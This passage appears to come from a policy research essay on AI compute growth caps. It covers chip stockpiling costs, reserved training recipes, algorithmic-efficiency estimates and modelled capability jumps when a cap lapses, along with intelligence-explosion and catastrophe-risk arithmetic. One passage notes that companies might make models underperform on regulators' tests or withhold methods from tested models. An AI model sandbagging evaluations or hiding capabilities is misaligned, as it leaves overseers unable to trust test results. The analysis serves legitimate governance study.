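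Bryant thought in early October 2026 that the big cloud companies probably wouldn't want to store chips that might go out of date, and noted that Amazon usually buys servers only a few months before a data centre opens. Later that month, TechSpot's *“Dark GPUs” at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) described internal Amazon emails obtained by Business Insider. Amazon had expected to receive about $5 billion of racks with Nvidia's GB300 chips in August, and about $3 billion more every month after that. Buyers worldwide spent $32 billion on GB300 chips in the last quarter of 2025. Some of Amazon's racks went to warehouses because the data centres weren't ready, and one team complained that it had no clear forecast of when anyone would install them. Amazon called storing finished racks "best business practice".

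A much larger figure appears in the Chinese financial press. 卜's article *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用* reports that AI companies hold nearly $350 billion of assets not yet in service. These assets can include unfinished buildings and power equipment, so the figure is not a good measure of stored chips.

Developers also sign contracts for chips they don't have yet. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google, to be delivered over several years. It also has a $44.6 billion contract with Nscale, a London start-up, and may be able to cancel without penalty if Nscale delivers late. A contract like this gives a developer a place in the queue for chips without having to store any. The chips count as a stockpile only once they arrive, but under a growth cap the contract would be a fairly cheap way to prepare for the cap's end.

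### The cost of holding a chip for two years

If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, chips bought for $100 and stored for two years lose $55 of their value. A dollar then buys 1.49² = 2.2 times as much performance, so the same performance would cost $45. Epoch AI's 90% range for the growth rate is 36% to 66% a year, which gives a loss of between $46 and $64.

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) spreads the cost of chips evenly over four years, as an accountant might. This gives a similar loss of $50 after two years. The $50 and the $55 are estimates of the same loss, so adding them would count it twice.

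Some chips will also break. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that people disagree about how long AI chips last. If 5% a year became unusable, the stock would lose about another $4 in value. That assumed rate is probably too high for chips stored without power. Interest costs more, adding $19 at an assumed 9% a year.

| Cost of storing $100 of chips for two years | |
|---|---|
| Better chips become available for the same money | $55 |
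| Failures, at 5% a year | $4 |
| Interest, at 9% a year | $19 |
| Total | $78 |

Storage and insurance would add to the cost. A developer that is confident it can buy chips in two years would do much better to wait and pay $45. Storing chips makes sense mainly if the developer fears that new rules or a long queue will make them unavailable by then.

A working chip loses value too, but it earns money in the meantime. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second data centre, Colossus 2. Even if that part is as large as all of Colossus 1, the price comes to about $25,000 a year per H100-equivalent, and an H100 cost about $26,000 to buy in 2025. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying well above the usual rate, and the owner has to cover electricity and the building. Still, at a price close to this, the income from a chip would cover its purchase price long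 before the two years are up.

### If compute is scarce, why would anyone hold spare chips?

One objection to stockpiling is that nobody has chips to spare. Epoch AI estimates that demand for AI output, measured in tokens (short pieces of text), is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce it is growing 3.4-fold. The demand estimate relies on imperfect proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes, but prices also suggest that demand is outgrowing supply. Hourly chip rents rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that rents for four-year-old H100s had been falling but then began to rise sharply, because there was enough demand to keep every chip in use, old or new.

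The objection is right about chips left idle on purpose. At current rental prices, a company would have to be very worried about future supply to leave a working chip switched off. The chips in Amazon's warehouses seem to be waiting for electricity, and there is no sign that Amazon is saving them for a later training run. Audited reports of idle compute could show whether other companies are holding chips back on purpose.

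Chips that serve customers today are also a reserve for later training, and scarcity gives companies a reason to buy more of them. The reserve costs the developer nothing, or even earns a profit, until the developer moves the chips to training and loses the revenue from customers.

A developer that moves chips from serving customers to training could lose a lot of revenue. Anthropic was reportedly approaching $45 billion a year in revenue in May 2026. If it had used half of its serving chips for a 90-day training run, it might have lost about $5.5 billion in sales, and some customers might have moved to a rival permanently. But OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so a leading developer could probably afford the lost sales if it expected a much stronger model. The cost of losing customers is harder to estimate, and contracts with large businesses might rule out such a sudden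 cut in service.

Companies already ration their customers when they run short of computing capacity. Second Thoughts describes AI providers, especially Anthropic, tightening usage limits or charging by use. It also says that Anthropic accidentally made its coding tool worse at least three times by trying to free up capacity. A developer could ration more strictly, starting with free users.

The developer might not need to take any chips away from serving customers. In Dean and Larsen's example figures, research and development uses about three times as much of a company's computing power as serving customers does. Under a cap on the largest run, the developer could use its research chips for a bigger run as soon as the cap ended, though this would delay experiments. Under a cap on total training, it would probably have moved more of those chips to serving customers, and getting them back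 would be more expensive.

### Why a late build-up is slow

A developer without a reserve could try to build one once it knew the cap was about to end. How long this takes depends on the scale. Epoch AI's estimates of lead times are:

- almost nothing for renting up to about $30 million of chips;
- about half a year for buying $30 million to $1 billion of chips;
- one to two years for a $3 billion data centre;
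- two to three years for a very large data centre and its power plant, at $10 billion to $30 billion;
- four to five years for a new cutting-edge chip factory.

As a rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to build time, though some sites are faster or slower. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus 1 in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion site will probably take four to five years. A developer that waited until the cap ended would usually be at least a year behind one that had prepared. What a developer could do in the first few months after the cap would depend almost entirely on sites it had begun one to three years earlier.

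Developers can stockpile chips while they wait for data centres and electricity, but they can't train with them until they have both. Bryant reports that American data centre developers face a shortfall through 2028 of about a third of the power needed to run the chips that Morgan Stanley expects to be sold. Half of the large data centre projects announced for 2026 had not started construction by October.

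It could still put the stored chips into buildings that already have power. Bryant mentions a suggestion from the research firm BloombergNEF that companies replace old chips in existing data centres with Nvidia's latest ones. Berg and Ho assume that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year. Replacing two-year-old chips with new ones would then give about twice as much compute (1.4² ≈ 2) from the same electricity, provided the building could cool them. Installation takes from weeks to three months, so a company with a warehouse of new chips could double a site's training capacity within three months. That advantage is real but small compared with the 31-fold margin that a company like Anthropic might have without storing any chips.

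## Improved methods and training data kept ready

A training recipe is cheaper to store than a chip and easier to hide than a finished model, because much of it is code, notes and what the staff remember. But a developer can usually use a new recipe in its next permitted run, so it has little reason to store one, and capability rises steadily from model to model. A recipe causes a sudden jump in capability only if the developer keeps it secret, a rule forbids its use, or it improves results only in runs larger than the cap allows.

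### Testing a change before a large run

Full-size training runs are too expensive for trying out ideas. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "scaling ladder", in which staff test each change to the training recipe on a series of larger and larger models. They keep the change if it reliably saves compute across sizes without making training unstable or lowering test scores.

To measure the saving, they first train models with the old recipe and fit a curve to the results. The curve relates training compute, C, to the loss, L, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A standard form is

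L = c + a × C^(−b),

where c is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and a and b are constants. If a model with the change reaches loss L using compute C, the old recipe would have needed (a / (L − c))^(1/b) to get there. The compute efficiency of the change is the ratio of the two:

CE = (a / (L − c))^(1/b) / C.

Since b is often around 0.1, cutting the removable part of the loss by 1% has the same effect as using about 11% more compute.

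Staff then extend the trend to the size of the planned run. This works only if the small runs resemble the large one. A large run may have to repeat its data because there isn't enough, but a small run normally wouldn't. Beam's developers therefore limit the data for the smaller models so that the tests include the effect of repetition.

Developers can extrapolate training settings in a similar way. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) uses tests on models with 100 million and 500 million parameters to predict good settings for further training of a model with 8 billion. The search took 8.15 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 92% less than a search on the large model.

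Suppose each rung of a ladder of test runs takes a tenth of the compute of the next, and the top rung takes 1% of the compute of the planned run. Testing one change on every rung then takes about 1.1% of the planned run's compute. Under a cap on total training compute, a hundred such tests would use more of the allowance than the planned run itself.

A developer can use the same ladder to prepare for a run that the cap forbids. In the earlier estimate, Anthropic's chips could do a run 31 times the size of a permitted one. The permitted run would be about 3% of the size of the forbidden one, which is above the top rung in this example. A developer could therefore do its usual tests for the forbidden run without breaking a per-run cap.

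### Tasks, techniques and data that a developer can save

Post-training techniques are the quickest part of a recipe to use, because a developer can apply them to a checkpoint it already has. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. However, much of that gain came from using more compute for reinforcement learning, and that compute could count toward a cap.

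Reinforcement learning also needs tasks where the model's success can be checked automatically. A developer can build or buy these tasks in advance. A task probably keeps its value until models solve it nearly every time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including such tasks.

Generating text takes little compute. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes, so a model with 100 billion active parameters would use 2 × 10²³ FLOP to write a trillion tokens. A million H100s running at a tenth of their peak speed could do that in about half an hour. If the developer kept only 1% of the output, collecting a trillion tokens would still take less than three days.

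The AI Futures Project lists generating training data in advance and continued human work on making inference cheaper among the biggest pitfalls of a pause on training. Even if a rule reserved compute for customers, a customer could generate the data and sell it back to the developer, or the developer could train on its records of customers' use. The project proposes that companies agree to do neither.

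It is less clear how much stored data could raise capability. Data written by a model mostly passes on what that model can already do. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Training on such data reduces the compute needed for a second model but doesn't make it better than the teacher. Data that can be checked automatically is a partial exception, because the developer can keep only the successful attempts. Stored data also becomes outdated, because next year's model will probably write better data. Generating it early makes most sense if the developer expects a rule against generating it later.

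### How fast recipes improve

The most widely used estimate, made in 2024 from 231 language models dating from 2012 to 2023, is that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026). Researchers usually round this to a threefold gain in efficiency each year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses 3 as a conservative figure, but several newer estimates are much higher.

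*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that never took the same tests. Epoch AI reports the study's main estimate, which is that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far and measures how fast that minimum falls. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article in February 2026, guesses a factor of 10 a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but admits that his guess could easily change.

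Controlled experiments give lower figures. Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, 2026) trained small models with public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and found a gain of 1.57 times a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) combined their own small experiments with published estimates and could account for a gain of 2.1 times a year between 2012 and 2023.

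The table shows how fast effective compute would grow under Nardo's cap of 0.2 OOM a year if each estimate were right.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models only | 1.57× | 2.5× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 3.3× |
| The 2024 estimate | 3× | 4.8× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 9.5× |
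| Ho's guess | 10× | 16× |
| MIRI | 60× | 95× |

If Ho is right, effective compute under the cap would grow by more than the 13.5 times a year in the earlier example, which had no cap and assumed a threefold gain in efficiency. The cap would still slow growth a lot, because growth without it would then be about 45 times a year.

The highest figures probably overstate what a leading developer can gain. They measure how little compute someone needs to match a capability that already exists, and distillation from a stronger model makes that much easier. Ho also accepts a criticism of his own earlier work, that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the statistics imply. Several estimates agree on 3 or 4 times a year, but this isn't very reassuring, because *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that they measure different things. One of them, from *The Price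 of Progress* (2025), is about the cost of running models, not training them. A range of 3 to 10 times a year seems reasonable for planning, though 2 is also possible.

Better data may explain more of the gain than better algorithms. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, Patel and Han found that six years of progress in data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while progress in model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their yearly figure implies that the two together cut it by a factor of about 15, not the 44 that multiplying them would give. They think data quality might matter less for larger models, which can learn from almost any data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, also credits data for most of the gain, but saw signs by August 2025 that new algorithms were starting to contribute more.

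### Secret and forbidden methods

If training efficiency triples every year, a developer that trains a new model every six months with its latest methods gets 1.7 times as much from each run as from the last. At Ho's rate, about tenfold a year, it gets 3.2 times as much. If the developer instead saved three years of improvements and used them all at once, the gain would be 27-fold, or 1,000-fold at Ho's rate. The final model would be no better than if the developer had used each improvement as it came, and rivals would have been ahead for most of the three years.

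A developer might still leave its best methods out of the models it submits for testing if the regulator reacted to capability. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure frontier models and adjust its compute rules accordingly. It expects that some companies might make their models underperform on the tests, and thinks auditors could probably catch this. Withheld methods would be harder to catch, because the tested models really would be weaker.

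A secret method that one developer already uses can also cause a jump at other companies if it leaks. A rival whose methods were nine months behind would make its next permitted training run 2.3 times as efficient at the 2024 rate of progress, or 5.6 times at Ho's, without breaking the cap.

Banned methods could build up on a larger scale under an international deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, discusses Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China. The deal would pause software progress from about 2030 while chip stocks kept growing. Companies could still research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Davidson points out that the banned methods would become a software overhang, and that a country or company that broke the deal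 could gain a big advantage almost instantly by using all of them.

Davidson doesn't estimate the size of this overhang. Three years of gains at the 2024 rate multiply to 27, but that is probably too high because improvements overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested, the result was 7.9 times as efficient as the oldest recipe, whereas multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7. "Almost instantly" also describes post-training and inference methods better than pre-training methods, which need a new run, though that run would be short given how many chips Plan A allows.

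Nardo's cap doesn't ban any methods, so it would not create this overhang. A regulator might add a ban if better methods were raising capability too fast under the cap. The ban would slow progress while it lasted, but would lead to a larger jump in capability if it failed.

Better methods also make secret training runs easier. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that as efficiency improves, developers can train dangerous models below a fixed compute threshold, and eventually on small clusters that nobody monitors. If efficiency triples each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years.

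### Gains that depend on scale

Efficiency gains can look very different in small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 2024 study's finding that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed known innovations one at a time from a small model and measured how much more compute the model needed without each one. Even with generous allowances for innovations they hadn't tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

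They then compared two designs at a range of sizes: the LSTM, a leading design for language models before 2017, and the Transformer, the basis of most of today's. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly poor standard of prediction, and 29 times less to reach a better one. When the researchers extrapolated to the compute that notable models used in 2023, the gap grew to 352 times. A better balance between model size and the amount of data added a factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. Measured in orders of magnitude, the two changes made up 88% of the gain the researchers could account for.

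If this is right, a cap on C also slows A. A modern Transformer design appears to become 63% more efficient every year when measured against an LSTM, simply because developers train it with more compute, but it shows no progress when measured against an ordinary Transformer. The 63% figure reflects the study's trend, in which compute grows about 4.1-fold a year. If compute grew only 1.58-fold a year, the same relationship would give an apparent gain of about 17%. The table above assumes that efficiency keeps improving at its old rate under the cap, so it probably overstates growth.

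There are good reasons to be cautious about this. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic. Ho also notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily.

Scale can help or hurt a developer with an untested recipe. A ladder can identify a method whose advantage grows with scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tested a new architecture whose loss exponent (b in the formula) was 0.1168, compared with 0.1113 for the standard one. Those figures imply that its advantage grows by about 12% with every tenfold increase in compute. In a run 31 times the permitted size, its advantage would be only 18% larger than under the cap. The advantage of an advance like the Transformer would be about 3.3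 times larger, on top of the 31-fold increase in compute.

According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Other methods may help only larger models. Training models to reason with reinforcement learning, for example, would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, but it became very important for larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute make such methods harder to discover as well as harder to use. A developer with many untested methods would therefore not know how useful they were until the cap ended. It would probably then do some medium-sized training runs first, which would delay a burst by weeks or months.

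### How much compute new methods need

A cap could limit the supply of new methods if inventing them took a lot of compute. For evidence, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their predecessors. He then found the paper that introduced each one. Where the papers gave enough detail, he added up the operations in the reported experiments and noted the total speed of the chips.

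The number of operations used to develop a method can be a poor guide to how fast the hardware had to be. The original Transformer paper used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. ZeRO, a way to spread training over many chips, took a negligible number of operations but needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, often because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and don't need a full training run to show that they work.

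Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under various caps. A limit on total operations equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The result is more worrying for the growth caps discussed here, because they are all far looser than either limit.

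Counting innovations treats them all as equally valuable, but Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a few matter far more than the rest. The Transformer, the most valuable change in their study, would still have fit within both of Barnett's limits, so researchers could have invented it under such a cap, though they might not have learned how good it was.

The study probably understates how much compute research takes, because it leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, post-training methods and anything closed companies keep to themselves. But researchers short of compute would use it more carefully, for example by stopping unpromising experiments sooner.

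Research is also becoming more compute-intensive. Among innovations that used significant compute, the amount used grew 2.5-fold a year. Barnett expects the median to reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028 if that trend continues. A developer allowed 10²⁶ FLOP a year could then run ten such projects with a tenth of its allowance. If the allowance grew only 1.58-fold a year, the number of projects it could run would fall by more than a third every year. A cap on total training compute would therefore slow research more and more.

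AI systems that choose experiments well could make up for some of this. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting pre-training data or fine-tuning a model. The models and experts designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent did all the programming. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. The researchers measured how much compute a model needed to match the best human attempt at each problem.

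The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282, against $9,123 for a human expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, a 16-fold increase per year. If this growth carried over to frontier research, it would easily outweigh the constraint of a cap on total training compute. The cap wouldn't count the compute the models use to think, because that is inference.

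This finding may not carry over fully to frontier research, which often lacks the quick, reliable scores that came with these problems. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, although the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. The final results also improved much more slowly than efficiency, doubling relative to the experts' about every 15 months.

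The models mostly tuned or combined known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI model classify 540 of the submissions, and it found no genuinely new component in any of them. The human experts didn't produce one either. Tuning and combining are the kind of work that produces gains on a scaling ladder, so AI could still help refine recipes considerably faster without inventing a successor to the Transformer.

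## How stored inputs could turn into a sudden jump

If a growth cap ends suddenly, a developer can use its spare chips and saved training methods in the same training run, and their effects multiply. Held-back models add little to the jump, because releasing even the best of them only raises publicly available capability to the level the cap already allowed.

### A cap that lapses after three years

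The numbers in this example are illustrative. A developer starts with 160,000 H100-equivalents under a cap that limits any single training run to 10²⁶ FLOP in the first year. It uses 30% of its chips for a permitted run of about 60 days and the rest to serve customers and run experiments. Each year the cap rises by a factor of 1.6 and the developer's chip stock grows by a factor of 2.5, slightly slower than the world's stock grew in the year to mid-2026.

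After three years, the cap allows 4.1 times as much training compute as at the start (1.6³), but the developer has 15.6 times as many chips (2.5³). A permitted 60-day run uses only 8% of those chips. The cap then lapses, and the developer does the largest run it can.

| Change | Factor |
|---|---|
| Chips grew faster than the cap, (2.5/1.6)³ | 3.8 |
| Share of chips on the run rises from 30% to 90% | 3 |
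| Run lasts 90 days instead of 60 | 1.5 |
| **Training compute, relative to the last permitted run** | **17** |
| A withheld recipe triples algorithmic efficiency | 3 |
| **Effective compute, relative to the last permitted run** | **51** |

If effective compute grows 4.8 times a year under the cap, as in the earlier examples, a 51-fold jump equals two and a half years of growth. Training compute alone would need more than eight years to rise that much at the capped rate, but the jump would seem smaller to the public than that figure suggests because recipes also improve under the cap. The jump would arrive in one step about three months after the cap ended, or a few months later if the developer first had to move chips or test the recipe at intermediate sizes.

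The next table changes one factor at a time. The last column shows how many years each jump would take if effective compute grew 4.8-fold a year.

| Change to the example | Jump in effective compute | Years of capped growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51× | 2.5 |
| Chips grow no faster than the cap | 14× | 1.7 |
| Chips grow 3.3 times a year | 120× | 3.0 |
| Share of chips rises only to 50% | 29× | 2.1 |
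| Run still lasts 60 days | 34× | 2.3 |
| Run lasts nine months | 150× | 3.2 |
| No withheld recipe | 17× | 1.8 |
| Withheld recipes worth 27× | 460× | 3.9 |

Recipes have the widest range. The 27-fold case represents three years of banned methods and is probably too high. A nine-month run would make the jump larger but less sudden, because it would delay the jump by six months.

The gain from using a larger share of its chips depends on the share a developer starts with. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that training runs can grow faster than a developer's total chip stock. This can't continue once a run takes up nearly all the chips, so a developer that already trains with most of its chips would have little left to add. Anthropic, by contrast, could have done a run about 31 times the size of a permitted one from the first day of the cap.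 With the same three years of growth and the same recipe, its jump would be about 350-fold, or half that if half of its chips were at small or scattered sites.

### If the cap stays in force

While the cap holds, spare chips and longer runs can't raise training compute above the limit, so only better training methods can produce a jump. A threefold gain in efficiency equals about eight months of capped growth in effective compute, so the jump shrinks from two and a half years of progress to about eight months.

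How quickly a developer could accumulate a threefold gain depends on whether the cap also covers experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as depending on compute for experiments. In that model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of an AI system's time horizon, the length of task it can usually complete, measured in human working time. The paper estimates recent algorithmic progress at a factor of about 3.5 a year.

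A cap of 0.2 OOM on all training would cut the growth of training compute, measured in orders of magnitude, to about a third of its recent rate. If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion, efficiency would rise by a factor of only 1.5 a year, and the developer would need nearly three years to achieve a threefold gain. Barnett's finding that many useful methods took little compute to invent suggests that the slowdown would be milder. A cap on only the largest run would not restrict experiments, so a year might be enough for the same gain.

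### Resuming at the old rate or catching up

The 51-fold figure depends on a developer being able to turn a sudden increase in compute into a correspondingly better model. AI Impacts contrasts two simple views of what happens when a developer pauses bigger training runs and then resumes them. On one view, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves the developer two years behind for good. On the other, progress follows an underlying curve, and the developer quickly catches up to where it would have been without the pause. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

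In the three-year example, the developer catches up completely on compute. Its 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP run after the cap lapses is the largest its chips could have done at that date, even without a cap. Any remaining shortfall must come from what the developer missed while the cap was in force.

Part of that is practical experience. A team would do better on a 10²⁸ FLOP run if it had done a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier, though AI Impacts doesn't know how much better. It suggests asking how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of that size in 2018. That comparison probably exaggerates the problem for a growth cap, because a team in 2018 would also have lacked several years of research on recipes. Under a cap, that research continues, and the developer can practise on a somewhat larger run every year.

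The developer would also have missed some of the revenue, investment, researchers, useful data and faster research that better models bring. AI Impacts concludes that these feedback loops make full catch-up less realistic. If the developer achieved only half of the 51-fold jump, measured in orders of magnitude, the jump would be about sevenfold, or 15 months of capped growth.

In at least one forecasting model, developers catch up almost completely after a short delay. Lifland reports that Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training, with research continuing, would push dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. A rule that slowed research itself would have a more lasting effect. In the same modelling, if a developer always waited 14 days before using a new model for AI research, fully automated AI research would arrive a median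 of about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A cap on the largest run is more like the pre-training delay, since research can continue. But a result for six weeks is weak evidence about three years, in which a developer would skip several sizes of model.

Catch-up also requires the cap to end suddenly, or the developer to evade it. AI Impacts lists several ways a cap could end suddenly: it could expire on a fixed date, a court could strike it down, or a government could repeal it after a rival country's breakthrough. A gradual end would be much less dangerous. Suppose that after three years the regulator let the limit grow by a factor of 4.5 a year, roughly the historical rate, while the developer's stock of chips kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. A sudden end would let the developer increase its training compute 17-fold at once,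 but under this gradual rise the limit would take almost five years to catch up with the developer's chips.

### Repeating the same path with fewer chips

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates how growing compute affects a developer that starts late. Capability, F, runs from 0 (an AI that fully automates software engineering) to 1 (an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks). Going from 0 to 1 at full speed takes 18 months, a figure from the AI Futures Project.

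The developer's total compute grows exponentially:

K(t) = K₀ × e^(Gt).

Capability rises at the speed

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

Here x is the share of compute that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is how much the developer's current model speeds up that research. The exponent ε determines how strongly research speed responds to compute. Gan sets it to 0.5, so quadrupling compute doubles the speed.

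Suppose the developer waits τ months before it starts. When it is u months into its delayed path, its total compute is K₀ × e^(G(τ + u)). That is e^(Gτ) times what it would have had at the same stage if it had started on time. It can therefore divide its research share by e^(Gτ) and still have exactly the same amount of research compute:

x₀ × e^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x₀ × K(u).

In the model, the speed of progress depends only on current capability and research compute. Both are the same as on the original path, so the developer reaches every milestone exactly τ months late. Gan calls this the replay identity.

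Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. A developer that starts a year late can therefore repeat the full-speed path with one eighth of its compute instead of one half. The permitted run in the three-year example shrank from 30% of the chips to 8% by the same arithmetic.

Replaying the path takes 18 months, as it did the first time, so the replay itself is not a burst. Whether a burst occurs depends on how the developer uses the compute it has freed. In the policy Gan studies most closely, the developer spends the first year entirely on safety research, then replays the path and puts all the spare compute into more safety research. The drawback is that customers get no service until month 30. If the developer instead returned to its old research share, it would progress faster than it ever did before the pause.

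The table uses Gan's equations to show how much faster, assuming the developer puts half its compute into capability research as soon as it resumes.

| Pause before the start | Compute at restart | Time to cover the 18-month path | Final delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 18 months | None |
| 1 year | 4× | 11 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 16× | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 3 years | 64× | 3.6 months | 22 months |

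On these assumptions, the developer never fully catches up, but after three years it makes 18 months of progress in less than four months. If chips grew 2.5 times a year, as in the three-year example, the same progress would take nearly six months. These figures are for a complete pause in capability research. Under a growth cap, some progress would continue, so the developer would have less to catch up on.

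A related danger is that one party breaks an agreement while others keep to it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper, estimates that a follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stays paused if it started at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it started after 24 months in which everyone complied but compute kept growing. Halving the assumed pace of AI progress raises the second figure only to 5.8 months. The other parties would therefore have less time to notice a violation and respond as the pause went on.

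### Why an early pause is safer than a late one

Gan also estimates how a pause changes the risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan's analysis separates state hazard, the monthly danger of operating an existing model, from step hazard, the danger of moving to a more capable one. During a pause, step hazard stops but state hazard continues.

A 12-month pause at the very start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, even if safety research achieves nothing during it. The developer spends the year with a fairly weak model, which adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. Afterwards, the developer has more compute and spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels, which removes 0.201.

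The balance changes for later pauses because the model the developer keeps running is more dangerous. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger from full-speed development comes in the last three months. A 12-month pause has no net effect on risk if it starts at month 12.8, and increases risk if it starts later.

If safety research works, that is another reason to pause early, because what researchers learn protects every later model. A somewhat later start could be better if stronger models made safety research much more productive and older knowledge went out of date. In one version, research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of the early knowledge is lost. A year-long pause then works best if it starts at month 9.2, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for a pause at the start of the period.

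Surprisingly, fast catch-up reduces risk in these results. This follows from the assumption that step hazard depends only on how far capability rises, not how fast. People who worry about bursts believe speed itself is dangerous, because it leaves less time for testing, safety work and government action. Gan acknowledges that faster catch-up could add risk if hazard rose more than proportionally with speed.

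At full speed, step hazard contributes 0.69 to the total, and a 25% rise in it would wipe out the benefit of the early pause. After that pause, the developer passes through the riskier later stages about 1.4 times as fast, which could plausibly make each step 25% more dangerous. After a three-year pause the developer would move several times as fast, so the assumption that speed doesn't affect step hazard would matter even more. The 75% starting risk, which comes from the AI Futures Project, is also contested. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%.

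### Using the chips to speed up research

A burst could be one very large training run or a faster return to normal development. A stock of chips could also run huge numbers of AI systems that do AI research, along with their experiments. If those systems built even better AI researchers, progress might keep accelerating, a process called an intelligence explosion.

Tom Davidson of Forethought estimates how much faster this would be if Plan A, the proposed US–China pause on software progress, broke down. Under Plan A, chip stocks would grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030, or roughly 100-fold by 2033. They would then grow more slowly, by roughly another 100-fold by 2040.

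Davidson then uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If compute rises by a factor k, the speed-up is

S = 5^(log₁₀ k) = k^0.7.

If each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion 5 times faster, then 100 times as much compute makes it 25 times faster (5 × 5), and 10,000 times as much makes it 625 times faster (5⁴), which Davidson rounds to 600. An explosion that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks in 2033, with 100 times as much compute, and less than a day in 2040, with 10,000 times as much.

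The exponent matters a great deal at this scale. The table compares Davidson's figures with Gan's exponent of 0.5 for how research speed responds to compute. The second row uses the chip growth from the three-year example.

| Increase in compute | Speed-up, 5× per tenfold | A year becomes | Speed-up, exponent 0.5 | A year becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 5× | 73 days | 3.2× | 115 days |
| 15.6× | 6.8× | 53 days | 4× | 92 days |
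| 100× | 25× | 15 days | 10× | 37 days |
| 10,000× | 625× | 14 hours | 100× | 3.7 days |

Both columns assume that an intelligence explosion would happen. Davidson thinks the stock of chips would matter most if there would be no explosion without it. If a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, building up chips could create a danger that wasn't there before. If an explosion was already 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up could hardly make things worse. He also points out that as chips spread, more companies and countries could start an explosion, and each would have a reason to go first if it feared that another might. Under Plan A, the threat of destroying a violator's data centres is meant to deter this.

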